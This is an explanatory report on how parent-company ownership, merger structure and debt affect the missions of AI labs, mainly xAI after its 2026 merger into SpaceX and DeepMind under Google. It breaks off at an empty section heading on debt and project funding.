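# Can an AI lab owned by a larger company keep its mission? Mergers, debt, reporting lines and the pursuit of AGI

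## What the question asks, and the companies it concerns

Several of the companies that train the most capable AI models belong to larger companies, which usually make their money from something else, such as search advertising or satellite internet. Many of these labs started with the stated mission of building artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the benefit of humanity. A company that buys such a lab gains the right to decide what the lab works on, how much it spends and whether it continues to exist. What happens to the mission then depends on many factors, including loan contracts, directors' duties, budgets and reporting lines.

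Most of the evidence concerns two labs, xAI and DeepMind. Elon Musk founded xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, in 2023. His rocket company SpaceX bought it in February 2026 and at first kept it as a separate subsidiary. By May, Musk had announced that xAI "will be dissolved as a separate company", according to Xinhua's *Musk says xAI to no longer operate as separate company* (2026), and within months SpaceX had absorbed it. DeepMind, a London lab that Google bought in 2014, sought more independence for years without success, then became the centre of Google's AI work. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make ChatGPT and Claude, serve as contrasts because they have no parent in another line of business.

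### The terms

AGI here means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Companies define it differently. Fortune (2023), covering the launch of xAI, described it as technology able to understand or learn tasks that humans can. That standard is looser, since a system might learn a task and still do it worse than a competent person. There is no entry for AGI in the glossary of SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its first public sale of shares.

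The same glossary does define a "frontier model", as "a leading-edge, sophisticated large language model, such as Grok". That makes Grok a frontier model by definition, regardless of how it compares with rival models. A more useful term is frontier development, which means training models that are among the most capable in the world at the time, so a lab can drop out of it if its models stop improving while others advance.

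A parent company holds all the shares of its wholly owned subsidiary. The subsidiary remains a legal person, so it can sign contracts, owe money and face lawsuits in its own name. A division is part of a company and has no separate legal existence.

A conglomerate is a group with several largely unrelated businesses under one parent. Alphabet, the parent of Google, fits that description fairly well. SpaceX is harder to classify. It owns rocket, satellite internet, social network and AI businesses, but it calls itself "vertically integrated", meaning that each business supplies the others. It plans to use its rockets to launch solar-powered satellites full of AI chips, and to send the results to users through Starlink, its satellite internet service. It expects to begin deploying those satellites as early as 2028. If the plan works, AI will be part of the rocket business's future; otherwise,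 the AI unit will be another business competing for the group's money.

### Two aims inside one mission

xAI launched in July 2023 with the stated mission to "understand the true nature of the universe", according to *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft* (Metz and McBride, 2023). Two days later, Musk told listeners more concretely that the plan was "to build a good AGI". DeepMind's founders used to say they aimed to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. The lab is now Google DeepMind, and its stated mission is to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity".

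Each of these missions contains two aims, and a lab could pursue one without the other. The capability aim is to build AGI. The public-benefit aim covers how the lab will build it, for whom and under what safeguards. In Musk's phrase, "build AGI" is the capability aim. The public-benefit aim appears only in the word "good" and in the goal xAI declared at the time, to develop AGI safely.

Ownership can push the two aims in opposite directions. A parent company that badly wants a better product by spring may double the lab's chips but halve its time for safety testing, which helps the capability aim and hurts the public-benefit aim. A parent that fears lawsuits might hold back a risky model and trim the research budget, which has the opposite effect. When people ask whether a lab "kept its mission" without saying which aim they mean, they tend to disagree even though each side is right about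 a different aim.

Changes in the wording of a mission are a poor guide to whether a lab has kept it, as xAI shows. On the company's current website, SpaceXAI's *Understand the Universe* describes the mission as building "AI tools that assist researchers" and does not mention AGI. But the sentences that DW's *AI Lexicon* (2024) quoted from the company's site almost two years before the purchase did not mention AGI either, only scientific discovery and "our collective understanding of the universe". The absence of AGI from the current wording is therefore weak evidence of a retreat under new ownership.

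SpaceX, the parent company, has adopted xAI's founding phrase about the true nature of the universe into its own mission, between making life multiplanetary and extending the light of consciousness to the stars. heise online's *Elon Musk merges SpaceX with xAI* quotes Musk's letter to employees about the merger, in which he set them the task of "scaling to make a sentient sun", a goal that it would be hard to hold anybody to.

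Names are also a poor guide to a lab's aims. In October 2026 Musk said he would rename the AI unit SpaceXSI, for "super intelligence". He was following President Trump's push to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026), so the new name is not good evidence of a bolder capability aim.

### Signs of commitment

A parent company's actions are better evidence, and five things are worth watching: how much money and computing power it gives the lab, the standing of the lab's models, who chooses the research, who stays at the lab, and which promises are still binding.

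Money is the easiest to measure, and by capital expenditure SpaceX looks more like an AI company than a rocket company. Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets, which for AI are mainly chips and data centres. In 2025 the AI segment accounted for $12.7 billion of the $20.7 billion SpaceX reports, or 61%. The accounts treat xAI as though SpaceX had owned it throughout. The share rose to 76% in the first quarter of 2026 and to 86% in the second, or $15.8 billion of $18.4 billion, according to figures in Fortune (2026).

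However, the AI segment also contains the social network X and a business that rents out computing power. In the third quarter the segment's revenue nearly tripled, from $2.56 billion to $7.56 billion, and overtook Starlink's. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) lists Anthropic and Google, which both compete with Grok, among the customers leasing capacity. The rent may pay for the next generation of Grok, or the chips may just be used for a rival's work. The share of computing power used to train the lab's own models is therefore a more useful figure than capital spending, which looks the same in either case.

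A lab can also have plenty of money and still fall behind, so the standing of its models counts separately. SpaceX claims that Grok reached frontier level on GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-written science questions, within two years of its first release, faster than other developers had reported. This is weak evidence, because it is a single benchmark picked by a company selling shares. In the summer of 2026, Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind its June target, according to Nolan (2026) in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. But hard engineering can delay a model as easily as a parent company's neglect can, and Google has since released Gemini 4.

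It is harder to see from outside who chooses the research, though reporting lines and job titles help a little. Since August 2026 the head of Google DeepMind has reported to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, without holding the title of chief executive himself. At SpaceX, Musk is chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman of the board.

Departures from an AI lab can be misread as effects of its ownership. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reported on February 11, 2026, that half of xAI's founding team had left, but SpaceX had owned the company for only nine days. Some founders may have left because they expected the purchase, but departures on that scale mostly reflect conditions at xAI before the sale. Google's losses in 2026 are better evidence about an established parent company. They include Noam Shazeer, who co-led work on Gemini and went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, a Nobel laureate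 who went to Anthropic. People who leave for a rival lab are presumably still interested in AGI.

A buyer may also promise to set up a safety board, for example, or to keep the lab's technology out of certain uses. Whether the promise holds later depends on whether anyone outside the parent company can enforce it, because a parent that can withdraw it alone can do so at any time.

Of these signs, money and model rankings are almost entirely evidence about the capability aim, since a parent could double the budget while dropping every safeguard. Promises are mostly evidence about the public-benefit aim. The choice of research and the staff who remain are evidence about both, because the people who decide what to build commonly have a say in how carefully to build it.

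### Who owned what, and when

| Lab | Date | Event | Who controlled the lab afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | July 2023 | Musk announces xAI | Musk |
| xAI | March 2025 | xAI merges with X, formerly Twitter | Musk |
| xAI | February 2026 | SpaceX buys xAI | SpaceX, which Musk controls |
| xAI | June 2026 | SpaceX lists its shares on the stock market | SpaceX, with Musk holding about 82% of the votes |
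| xAI | July 2026 | xAI takes the name SpaceXAI | No change |
| DeepMind | 2010 | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman found DeepMind | Its founders and investors |
| DeepMind | 2014 | Google buys DeepMind | Google |
| DeepMind | 2015 | Google reorganises itself under a new parent, Alphabet | Alphabet |
| DeepMind | April 2023 | DeepMind merges with Google Brain, Google's other AI lab, to form Google DeepMind | Google, within Alphabet |
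| DeepMind | August 2026 | Hassabis gives up the post of chief executive and becomes chairman | No change |

The xAI deals in the table involved hardly any change of control. The company paid $33 billion in stock for X (Fortune, 2026), but Musk already owned X. SpaceX accounts for both that deal and its own purchase of xAI as transactions "between entities under common control". *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (Moon, 2026) dates the new name to five months after the purchase, and Musk was in charge before and after. The case can therefore show what happens when a lab's money, staff and legal identity are combined with those of a business that has other uses for them, but not what happens when a lab's founders hand control to an outsider.

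DeepMind is a better test of handing over control than xAI, because its founders gave up control and it has a twelve-year record under its owner, against less than a year for xAI. *The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026) draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis. Its publisher presents him as still pursuing AGI, as he set out to do, while taking Silicon Valley's money and fiercely criticising its leaders. In August 2026, Hassabis wrote to staff that he believed AGI was close. Hassabis, at least, has kept the capability aim, but whether DeepMind has kept both aims is a separate question.

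### The case for ownership and the case against

The argument for ownership starts with cost, because a lab that cannot pay for chips cannot pursue its capability aim, even if no owner dilutes it. Before its merger with SpaceX, xAI had billions of dollars of debt and little revenue, much of which came from Musk's other companies. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) presents the deal as a financial rescue.

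As the parent company, SpaceX supplied the ability to raise money on a scale that xAI could not. Its satellite internet business, Starlink, did not earn enough to cover the AI side's losses. In 2025 Starlink earned $4.4 billion from operations while the AI side lost $6.4 billion, not counting the $12.7 billion of capital spending. SpaceX as a whole ran an operating loss of $2.6 billion that year. xAI's last funding round as an independent company raised $20 billion, including $2 billion from Tesla, Musk's car company. A few months later SpaceX was offering 555,555,555 shares at an expected price of $135, or about $75 billion in total.

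A parent may also bring users to a lab. X and Grok together had about 550 million monthly users in March 2026, though only 117 million of them used Grok's AI features. In August, Pichai told Google staff that the company had the talent, computing power and distribution to compete.

However, a parent company has other goals. SpaceX wants to settle other planets, and its Space segment spent $3 billion on research and development for the Starship rocket in 2025. It also has public shareholders now. By early August its share price was roughly 50% below its peak of $211, and Fortune linked the fall in technology stocks to investors' worries about heavy spending with slow returns. Under such pressure, management may well prefer to rent out chips for income this quarter than to use them to train an experimental model.

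Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, made a similar complaint when he left in August 2026 to co-found an AI research company. He told the *New York Times* that working outside a public company leaves room for decisions that are not purely in the company's financial interest. His remark applies to any public company, whether or not it bought its lab. Dean's new company will still depend partly on Google's parent, Alphabet, which is a founding investor and will supply its computing power.

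The other objection is that ownership gives one person or one board the final say. At SpaceX that person is Musk, who holds 82.4% of the votes and can decide any matter put to shareholders. If he loses interest in AGI, or in building it carefully, the other shareholders can't outvote him. His votes also let him keep funding AI while the share price falls, which a chief executive who answered to many small shareholders might not be able to do.

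## How a triangular merger works and what it did for xAI

SpaceX bought xAI through a triangular merger, a purchase in which a new subsidiary of the buyer merges with the target. This structure determined which company would hold xAI's contracts and debts afterwards. It has much less effect on who runs the lab, although some coverage suggested otherwise.

### Three ways to merge

A merger turns two legal entities into one. The surviving company automatically takes over, by law, everything the other one had, including its debts, so nobody has to transfer each contract separately.

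In a direct merger, the target merges into the buyer and disappears. A triangular merger adds a third company, a shell that the buyer forms and wholly owns, with no business of its own. In a forward triangular merger, the target merges into the shell. In a reverse triangular merger, the shell merges into the target. The target's old shares turn into shares of the buyer (or cash), and at the same moment the buyer's shares in the shell turn into shares in the target. The shell disappears, and the target survives with the buyer as its only shareholder.

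| Form | What merges into what | Target's contracts and licences | Target's liabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct merger | Target into buyer | Pass to the buyer | Become the buyer's own |
| Forward triangular merger | Target into the buyer's shell | Pass to the shell | Pass to the shell, not the buyer |
| Reverse triangular merger | The buyer's shell into the target | Stay with the target | Stay with the target |

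A common reason for preferring the reverse form is that many contracts forbid a party to hand them on without consent. A data-centre landlord or a publisher that licenses text for training may well insist on such a term. SpaceX's *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026), the contract for the purchase of xAI, also bars assignment "whether by operation of law or otherwise". Drafters add those words to cover mergers, which move contracts without anybody assigning them.

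After a direct or forward triangular merger, a landlord can argue that its tenant no longer exists and that another company has taken over the lease. After a reverse triangular merger, the tenant is the same company with a new owner, so that argument is much weaker, though it might still succeed depending on the contract's wording and the law that governs it. A change-of-control clause is a separate problem because it applies when the owner changes, even if the company that signed the contract survives.

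Government permissions can also depend on who owns a company. SpaceX and xAI said their deal might require antitrust filings, approval under foreign-investment rules and notices to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which oversees contractors' security clearances.

### Two mergers in one day

SpaceX and xAI signed the merger agreement on January 31, 2026, and closed the deal on February 2. SpaceX had formed two shell companies in Nevada, K2 Merger Sub Inc. and K2 Merger Sub 2 LLC. At the closing, K2 Merger Sub Inc. merged into xAI's parent corporation, X.AI Holdings Corp., which became a wholly owned subsidiary of SpaceX. Immediately afterwards, X.AI Holdings Corp. merged into K2 Merger Sub 2 LLC, a limited liability company, and ceased to exist. The LLC then took the name X.AI Holdings LLC.

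The deal was a reverse triangular merger followed by a merger that works much like a forward one. Three days later, Reuters' *The sale of xAI comes with tax, financial and legal benefits* reported that Musk had decided to keep xAI as a wholly owned subsidiary. The business did remain in a wholly owned subsidiary, but the corporation in which investors had bought shares had ceased to exist on the day of the deal.

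The second merger gave up the advantage of the reverse form for any contract that X.AI Holdings Corp. had signed itself, but the loss was probably small. TaxProf Blog's *What the xAI Acquisition Means for a SpaceX IPO*, posted before the agreement became public, inferred from Nevada filings and press reports that the holding company sat above separate operating companies for xAI and X. Neither merger involved those operating companies, so their contracts stayed with them.

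The second step was for tax reasons. An American shareholder who swaps shares in one company for shares in another normally owes tax on the gain. If the deal counts as a "reorganization", the shareholder doesn't owe the tax until they sell the new shares. A plain share exchange qualifies only if the buyer pays entirely in its own voting stock, so if SpaceX had paid even one employee in cash, the exchange could have been disqualified for every shareholder.

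A reverse triangular merger on its own can include some cash, but the buyer must use voting stock to acquire control, meaning 80% of the votes and 80% of each class of non-voting shares. The target must also keep substantially all of its property, for which the usual benchmark is 70% of gross assets and 90% of net assets. A company with heavy debts can fairly easily fall short on net assets if it also pays cash to departing staff.

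SpaceX relied instead on a 2001 ruling by the US tax authority, Revenue Ruling 2001-46, which treats two linked mergers as one direct merger. According to TaxProf Blog, up to 60% of the price can then be paid in something other than stock, which left SpaceX plenty of room to offer xAI's staff cash. The agreement records only what the companies intend, and the tax authority could still disagree.

From the first day, tax law has disregarded the LLC and treated SpaceX as the direct owner of xAI's assets, but the LLC has been a separate legal person for contracts and lawsuits.

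### What 1,000 xAI shares became

Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) cites sources who said the deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. At those values, xAI's shareholders received about a fifth of the combined company.

Each xAI share converted into 0.1433 of a SpaceX share. The companies valued a SpaceX share at $526.59 when calculating withholding tax, which makes an xAI share worth $75.46. Current and former staff could choose to take that amount in cash for most kinds of vested shares. xAI had about 3.19 billion shares outstanding, worth $241 billion at that price. Options, stock units and shares that investors had promised to buy bring the total to roughly $250 billion.

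For a holder of 1,000 xAI shares the sum runs as follows:

- 1,000 × 0.1433 = 143.3, which the agreement rounds up to 144 SpaceX shares.
- 144 × $526.59 = $75,829. A member of staff who took cash for 1,000 shares got $75,460 before tax.
- On May 4, 2026, SpaceX split its shares five for one, so 144 shares became 720.
- 720 × $135 = $97,200 at the June flotation, using the price in SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026).

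The holder had 720 shares after the split. Multiplying the ratio by five at the start gives 716.5 instead, because the rounding came before the split. The holder was 28% better off at the flotation than in February. But by August the shares had traded as low as $104.83, according to the company profile that Google displays, and at that price the 720 shares were worth $75,478, or $18 more than the cash.

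The exchange also changed what xAI's backers owned. Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, invested $3 billion in xAI just before the merger and ended up with SpaceX stock. SpaceX had committed $2 billion to xAI in July 2025, and any xAI shares it held lapsed. Nobody outside SpaceX now owns shares in the lab alone, so an investor who wants Grok to beat its rivals but doesn't care about SpaceX's plans for Mars has no separate shares to vote or to sell in protest. The same is true of staff whose xAI options became SpaceX options.

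### One man on both sides

When unrelated companies negotiate a merger, each side tries to get a good exchange ratio for its own shareholders, but Musk controlled both SpaceX and xAI. xAI's only director approved the deal for xAI, and Musk signed as its president. Bret Johnsen, SpaceX's chief financial officer, signed for SpaceX and for both shell companies.

The two companies had separate lawyers, with Gibson Dunn & Crutcher acting for SpaceX and Sullivan & Cromwell for xAI, according to Berg (2026), in *Gibson Dunn, Sullivan & Cromwell Lead SpaceX, XAI Merger*. But a law firm takes instructions from its client's management, so separate counsel does little about a conflict of interest in top management. TaxProf Blog also noted the absence of fairness opinions, in which an investment bank states whether it finds a price fair to shareholders. Companies pay for these opinions, so they are modest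 protection at best, but one would at least have given an outside view of the value of two companies that were not publicly traded.

If SpaceX really was worth $1 trillion but xAI only $200 billion, the combined company would be worth $1.2 trillion. xAI's holders received a fifth of it, which would be worth $240 billion, so $40 billion would have moved to them from SpaceX's holders. A person with the same percentage of both companies would neither gain nor lose. Musk's gain or loss would be $40 billion multiplied by the difference between his two percentages. He reportedly held more than half of each company, so the difference would be less than 50 percentage points and the amount less than $20 billion. People who owned shares in only one of the companies were the most exposed to a wrong price.

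Those people had few ways to object. The deal needed a majority of the votes at each company and a majority of xAI's preferred stock, but no separate approval from holders without ties to Musk. Under Nevada law, xAI holders who had not consented could demand the fair value of their shares in cash. The agreement also included a term, common but more important than usual here, that a shareholder lawsuit over directors' duties would not count as a "material adverse effect". Neither company could therefore use such a lawsuit as grounds to back out.

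Suing has become harder since SpaceX listed its shares in June. Under the bylaws described in its prospectus, shareholders who want to sue on the company's behalf must together hold 3% of its shares, worth about $53 billion at the flotation price. To win against a director or officer, they must prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing breach of the law or an act beyond the company's powers. These rules will matter if Musk's interests again diverge from those of other shareholders over the lab.

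The deal also changed Musk's pay. SpaceX took over a stock award that xAI had granted him in November 2025, and in March 2026 replaced it with about 302 million restricted shares (post-split). He earns them in stages as SpaceX's market value rises from $1.065 trillion to $6.565 trillion, and only if the company also completes data centres in space that can deliver 100 terawatts of computing power a year. Although the award began at the AI lab, neither condition measures how capable or safe Grok is.

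### What the liability shield covers

A target's earlier liabilities do not "necessarily become liabilities of the parent" when the target ends up as a subsidiary, according to Gary Simon, a corporate lawyer whose comments to Reuters also appear in Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Gary Simon Discusses with Reuters Triangular Merger of SpaceX and xAI*. Reuters's claim that the structure protects SpaceX from any legal liability from xAI is too strong.

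Keeping xAI in a separate company does protect SpaceX. If a court orders an xAI company to pay damages, for instance over the sexualised images that Grok has produced, the claimant can pursue that company's assets but ordinarily not SpaceX's. SpaceX can still lose the whole value of the lab, for which it paid $250 billion in stock. It is also liable for its own actions, such as signing a contract, guaranteeing a loan or making a harmful decision. Courts can disregard the separation if an owner abuses it, for example by mixing the two companies' money, but they rarely do. SpaceX also accepted some obligations directly, including all of those under xAI's staff stock plans.

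The liability shield gives a parent some reason to leave a lab alone. The more the parent's managers run the subsidiary, the easier it is for a claimant to argue that the parent caused the harm, so a cautious general counsel might want the lab to keep its own officers, accounts and release decisions. This is the best argument that the structure favours independence, but its strength depends on how much the parent values the protection. Within about three months, SpaceX was ready to announce that xAI would no longer be a separate company.

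### A separate company without a say

The merger terms do not support Reuters's report that separate debts, liabilities and contracts allowed xAI "to run its operations independently". In the first merger, the directors and bylaws of SpaceX's shell company replaced xAI's. In the second, the holding company took on the officers of K2 Merger Sub 2 LLC, a shell SpaceX wholly owned, and the governing documents SpaceX had written for that shell. Johnsen, SpaceX's finance chief, had signed as the shell's president and so became the first president of X.AI Holdings LLC, unless SpaceX made a change in the two days before closing.

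The agreement's nine articles reserve no decisions for the lab, set no research budget, create no safety committee and don't mention AGI. The agreement replaced all earlier understandings about the deal, written or oral, and gave rights only to the companies that signed it and their successors. After the closing, SpaceX owned every other party, so if Musk had written a promise about xAI's mission into the agreement, only a SpaceX subsidiary could have sued SpaceX for breaking it.

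A parent can choose not to interfere, and a lab may have a lot of freedom for as long as that lasts. Keeping xAI in a separate company mostly made it easier for SpaceX to sell or float it later. While a lab's contracts, debts and staff sit in one company, the parent can do either by transferring a single set of shares. Once they are mixed with the parent's other business, someone has to separate them first. Only SpaceX could use this option, so it gave xAI no bargaining power.

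### What became of the shell

After Musk announced in May that xAI would be dissolved, the public changes were mostly to its name. The business became SpaceXAI on July 6. Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk's xAI Rebrands To SpaceXAI, Unveils New Logo* (2026) reported a new X handle and logo, and said the integration with SpaceX was complete. According to *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump’s AI order* (Constantin, 2026), Musk agreed to the next name, SpaceXSI, in reply to a user's question on X. He gave no date, and the unit's account still used the old name when the news came out.

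Journalists have described the lab as integrated, and *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (Chu, 2026) describes it as "consolidated" into SpaceX. These descriptions don't establish what happened to the legal entity. A company that changes its name still owes the same debts, but if X.AI Holdings LLC merged into SpaceX, SpaceX would owe the LLC's debts itself and the shield would no longer protect it from them. Claims against the LLC's operating companies would not move to SpaceX unless it also absorbed those companies.

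X.AI Holdings LLC, the company that survived the February mergers, still existed on June 3, after Musk's announcement. SpaceX defined "xAI" in its prospectus that day as the LLC and its subsidiaries.

The evidence for the months since then is weak and conflicting. Free Press Journal reported the integration complete in July, but in August the profile on Google still described SpaceXAI as a "wholly owned subsidiary". That profile cites no sources, and such profiles are often out of date. It remains unconfirmed whether SpaceX has merged the LLC out of existence or only renamed the business. Nevada's company register would show a merger, and SpaceX's first annual report as a public company should list its significant subsidiaries.

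It is plausible that SpaceX has moved the lab's staff and products into the parent company and kept the LLC to hold old debts and lawsuits. That would fit how most people would read Musk's announcement, and it would still protect SpaceX from earlier claims. It would do little to protect SpaceX from claims over what Grok does from now on if SpaceX itself runs the model. Creditors and claimants have a lot at stake in whether SpaceX has done this. It matters less to the lab's researchers, because SpaceX has been free to appoint and remove the lab's officers since the day of the purchase.

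## Debt kept in a subsidiary

For the first four weeks after the merger, xAI's debts stayed in xAI and its subsidiaries. SpaceX then took out a loan to repay most of them, and has kept raising money for the AI unit. The lab now has access to far cheaper money than it could have borrowed alone, but only if SpaceX decides to borrow it.

### How lenders reach a lab

A loan affects a lab's research most directly through interest, which the lab has to pay whether or not any money is left for training. Loans also come with covenants, promises that limit what the borrower may do. In *Creditor Control Rights and Firm Investment Policy*, Nini, Smith and Sufi (2009) found that 32% of the loan agreements they examined between banks and public companies explicitly limited capital expenditure. At an AI lab, such a limit would fall mostly on chips and data centres.

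A change-of-control clause lets lenders demand repayment when the borrower gets a new owner. Twitter had issued $1.7 billion of bonds before Musk bought it in October 2022. The next month the company had to buy back all but $27 million of them, according to SpaceX's prospectus, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1* (2026). A lab in that position needs a lot of cash just when its new owner is deciding what to do with the lab.

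A lab that spends far more than it earns has to go back to investors repeatedly, so the size of its next model is limited by how much they charge and whether they will lend at all. An established company with steady profits can go years without replacing its old loans, but xAI needed new money because it was spending much more on chips than it earned from Grok.

### What xAI owed

In February 2026 Reuters could not establish xAI's total debt, but it reported $12 billion inherited from X and at least $5 billion borrowed since. According to SpaceX, at the end of 2025 X owed $12.5 billion and xAI owed $4.99 billion in bonds and loans, which is close to what Reuters reported. Another $4.56 billion, which Reuters' figures left out, came under "other financings". These include deals where the company sells its chips to an investor and rents them back, on terms that accountants treat as a loan.

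The total was $22.05 billion at the end of 2025, up from $12.6 billion a year earlier. Finance leases bring the 2025 total to $23.3 billion, which explains the figure of about $23 billion in some news reports. *SpaceX refinanced debt with stopgap $20 billion loan before IPO filing* (Wang and French, 2026) incorrectly dates the $22.05 billion to the end of 2024.

Five loans and bonds made up $17.46 billion of the debt. The interest rates on xAI's two loans come from Octus' *SpaceX Lines Up $20B Goldman Sachs-Led Bridge Loan*, and the rest of the table comes from the prospectus. SOFR is a benchmark rate for overnight loans in dollars.

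| Borrower | Debt | Principal, end of 2025 | Interest rate | Due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | B-1 term loan | $6.50 billion | SOFR plus 6.5 points | 2029 |
| X | B-3 term loan | $5.97 billion | 9.5% | 2029 |
| xAI | Secured bonds | $3.00 billion | 12.5% | 2030 |
| xAI | Fixed-rate loan | $0.995 billion | 12.5% | 2030 |
| xAI | Floating-rate loan | $0.995 billion | SOFR plus 7.25 points | 2030 |

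Of the group's $22.05 billion of debt, $12.5 billion was X's and had nothing to do with AI. X's loans go back to Musk's purchase of Twitter, and xAI took them on when it bought X in March 2025. xAI's own bonds and loans came to about $5 billion. The rocket business added almost nothing, as SpaceX had not drawn on its $1.5 billion credit line.

The interest was high for businesses of that size. SpaceX's accounts, which include xAI and X for the whole of 2025, show $1.9 billion of interest expense, mostly on the AI segment's debts. That segment had revenue of $3.2 billion and lost $1.2 billion even before interest, depreciation and stock compensation, so in practice new investors and lenders were paying the interest on its old loans.

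### Why the merger did not force repayment

If the merger had triggered change-of-control clauses across these debts, xAI might have had to repay as much as $17.5 billion at once. Reuters gives two explanations for why the merger did not trigger them.

Sources said the deal's structure avoided triggering xAI's debt covenants. Under the debt contracts, an acquisition by a "permitted holder" also does not count as a change of control. Permitted holders include the principal investor, who was Musk, and his affiliates. Matt Woodruff, an analyst at the credit research firm CreditSights, said SpaceX would "presumably" qualify as an affiliate.

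The permitted-holder term probably mattered more than the triangular merger, which keeps the borrower in existence but still gives it a new owner. The lenders had backed Musk, and he was still in charge. A lab sold to an unrelated buyer would not have had this protection, however the merger was structured.

The arrangement did put SpaceX itself in default. The agreement for SpaceX's own credit line limited how much debt its subsidiaries could carry, and on February 2 SpaceX acquired a subsidiary whose debt far exceeded that limit. This was a technical default, meaning that SpaceX had broken a term of the agreement without missing a payment. SpaceX had borrowed nothing on the line, so the banks had no loans to call in, and they waived the default on March 2. Still, keeping the debt in the subsidiary was workable only as long as SpaceX's banks allowed it.

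xAI's bondholders did well. Reuters put the 12.5% bonds at 107 cents per dollar of face value before the merger. They rose to 111 after the first news of the deal and to 113.5 two days after it closed. On $3 billion of bonds, the whole rise was worth $195 million.

By a rough calculation, a buyer who held the bonds until 2030 would have earned about 10.5% a year at a price of 107 and a little under 9% at 113.5. SpaceX had not guaranteed the bonds, and the liability shield gave it the right to let xAI default, but investors evidently doubted that it would. A default would have wrecked SpaceX's plans to list its shares, so SpaceX had a strong reason to pay xAI's debts. Some buyers may also have hoped for early repayment at a premium.

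### The debt moves up

SpaceX took out a $20 billion bridge loan on March 2, the day its banks waived the default. A bridge loan is a short-term loan that the borrower plans to replace with longer-term financing. This one had an 18-month term, with two possible three-month extensions, and it paid off all five debts in the table. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s X, xAI to Repay $17.5 Billion Debt as SpaceX IPO Nears* (2026) reported the same day that lenders had heard they would be repaid but not where the money would come from.

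The refinancing did not reduce what the group owed. Wang and French report that total debt had fallen to $20.07 billion as of March 2, but the prospectus shows $29.1 billion at the end of that month. The lower figure is close to the bridge loan plus the $27 million of old Twitter bonds, so it probably leaves out the "other financings". The Next Web's *SpaceX used a $20 billion bridge loan to slash Musk’s debt costs* reports that those had reached about $9 billion by then, twice as much as three months earlier.

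The lab also remained liable, because X Corp., X.AI LLC and CTC Property LLC, the subsidiary with the data-centre campus, each guaranteed the whole $20 billion bridge loan. If SpaceX had failed to pay, lenders could have pursued any of them for the full amount. The AI unit's companies had swapped $17.5 billion of their own debt for a guarantee of their parent's larger debt, and SpaceX could also spend the loan on other things. The guarantee would have mattered only if SpaceX had got into serious trouble, but it shows that a liability shield can protect the parent without protecting the lab.

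The bridge loan's covenants barred SpaceX from selling Starlink or its other material businesses outside the group and from changing the nature of its business. They also limited what its subsidiaries could borrow. For the months the loan was outstanding, the lab probably could not have been sold or taken public without the lenders' consent, and it had little room to borrow for itself.

The loan also limited total debt. Net debt, after deducting 85% of unrestricted cash, could not exceed 3.75 times annual EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation). Based on the published accounts, SpaceX had net debt of about $15.7 billion on March 31 and EBITDA of about $6 billion over the previous year. The ratio was therefore about 2.6, which would leave room for about $6.8 billion of further borrowing. These figures are estimates because the loan has its own definition of EBITDA.

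A limit of this kind favours spending on hardware over spending on people, which matters most when a company is close to the limit. Suppose SpaceX spends $1 billion of its cash on chips. Net debt rises by $0.85 billion, and the room to borrow shrinks by the same amount. If it spends the $1 billion on researchers' salaries instead, net debt rises by the same $0.85 billion, but EBITDA also falls by $1 billion, which lowers the limit by $3.75 billion. The room to borrow then shrinks by $4.6 billion in all.

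SpaceX did not stay close to this arrangement for long. It raised about $86 billion by listing its shares in June, and on June 19 it had $100.8 billion in cash and similar assets, according to Axios' *After $86 billion IPO, SpaceX to borrow $20 billion*. It could have repaid the bridge loan from these funds, but SpaceX (2026) announced on June 23 that it was selling $25 billion of bonds to repay the loan, at rates from 5.35% for five years to 6.65% for thirty. The bonds are unsecured debts of SpaceX itself. Issuing them left the proceeds of the share sale free for other uses, of which AI is by far the largest.

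### What the lab gained

The bridge loan used for the refinancing had an interest rate of 4.58% at the end of March, or $916 million a year on $20 billion. The Next Web describes that as about half the earlier interest bill, so the refinancing saved roughly $0.9 billion a year.

Set that against the AI unit's capital expenditure in the second quarter of 2026, which was $15.83 billion over 91 days:

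- $15.83 billion ÷ 91 = $174 million a day
- $0.9 billion ÷ $174 million = 5.2 days

A full year's saving would have paid for about five days of chips and data centres. Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing* puts AI capital expenditure at $7.72 billion in the first quarter, and at that slower pace the saving would have paid for ten and a half days. The old interest bill was large compared with the lab's revenue, but it can't have been the main constraint on its research.

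The interest rate on new debt and the amount available mattered more. In 2025 xAI paid 12.5% on five-year bonds secured on its assets. A year later SpaceX paid 5.35% on unsecured five-year bonds. xAI raised $5 billion in its 2025 debt sale, and demand was modest even by the standards of risky debt. The same lenders seem very unlikely to have lent it $25 billion on any terms it could afford. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of having SpaceX as a parent, because SpaceX had $100 billion in the bank when it sold its bonds, and much of that had come from investors who were buying into the AI plans.

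Borrowing now also ties the lab's plans to SpaceX's credit rating. All three big rating agencies rated SpaceX as investment grade in June, but Moody's said the AI build-out was constraining the rating, and S&P expected cash deficits for several years, "especially in the AI business". If the lab spends so much that SpaceX loses its investment-grade rating, borrowing will also become more expensive for the rocket and satellite businesses. Managers of those businesses have a reason to care about the lab's budget that they did not have when xAI had its own creditors.

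### When debt stops a good project

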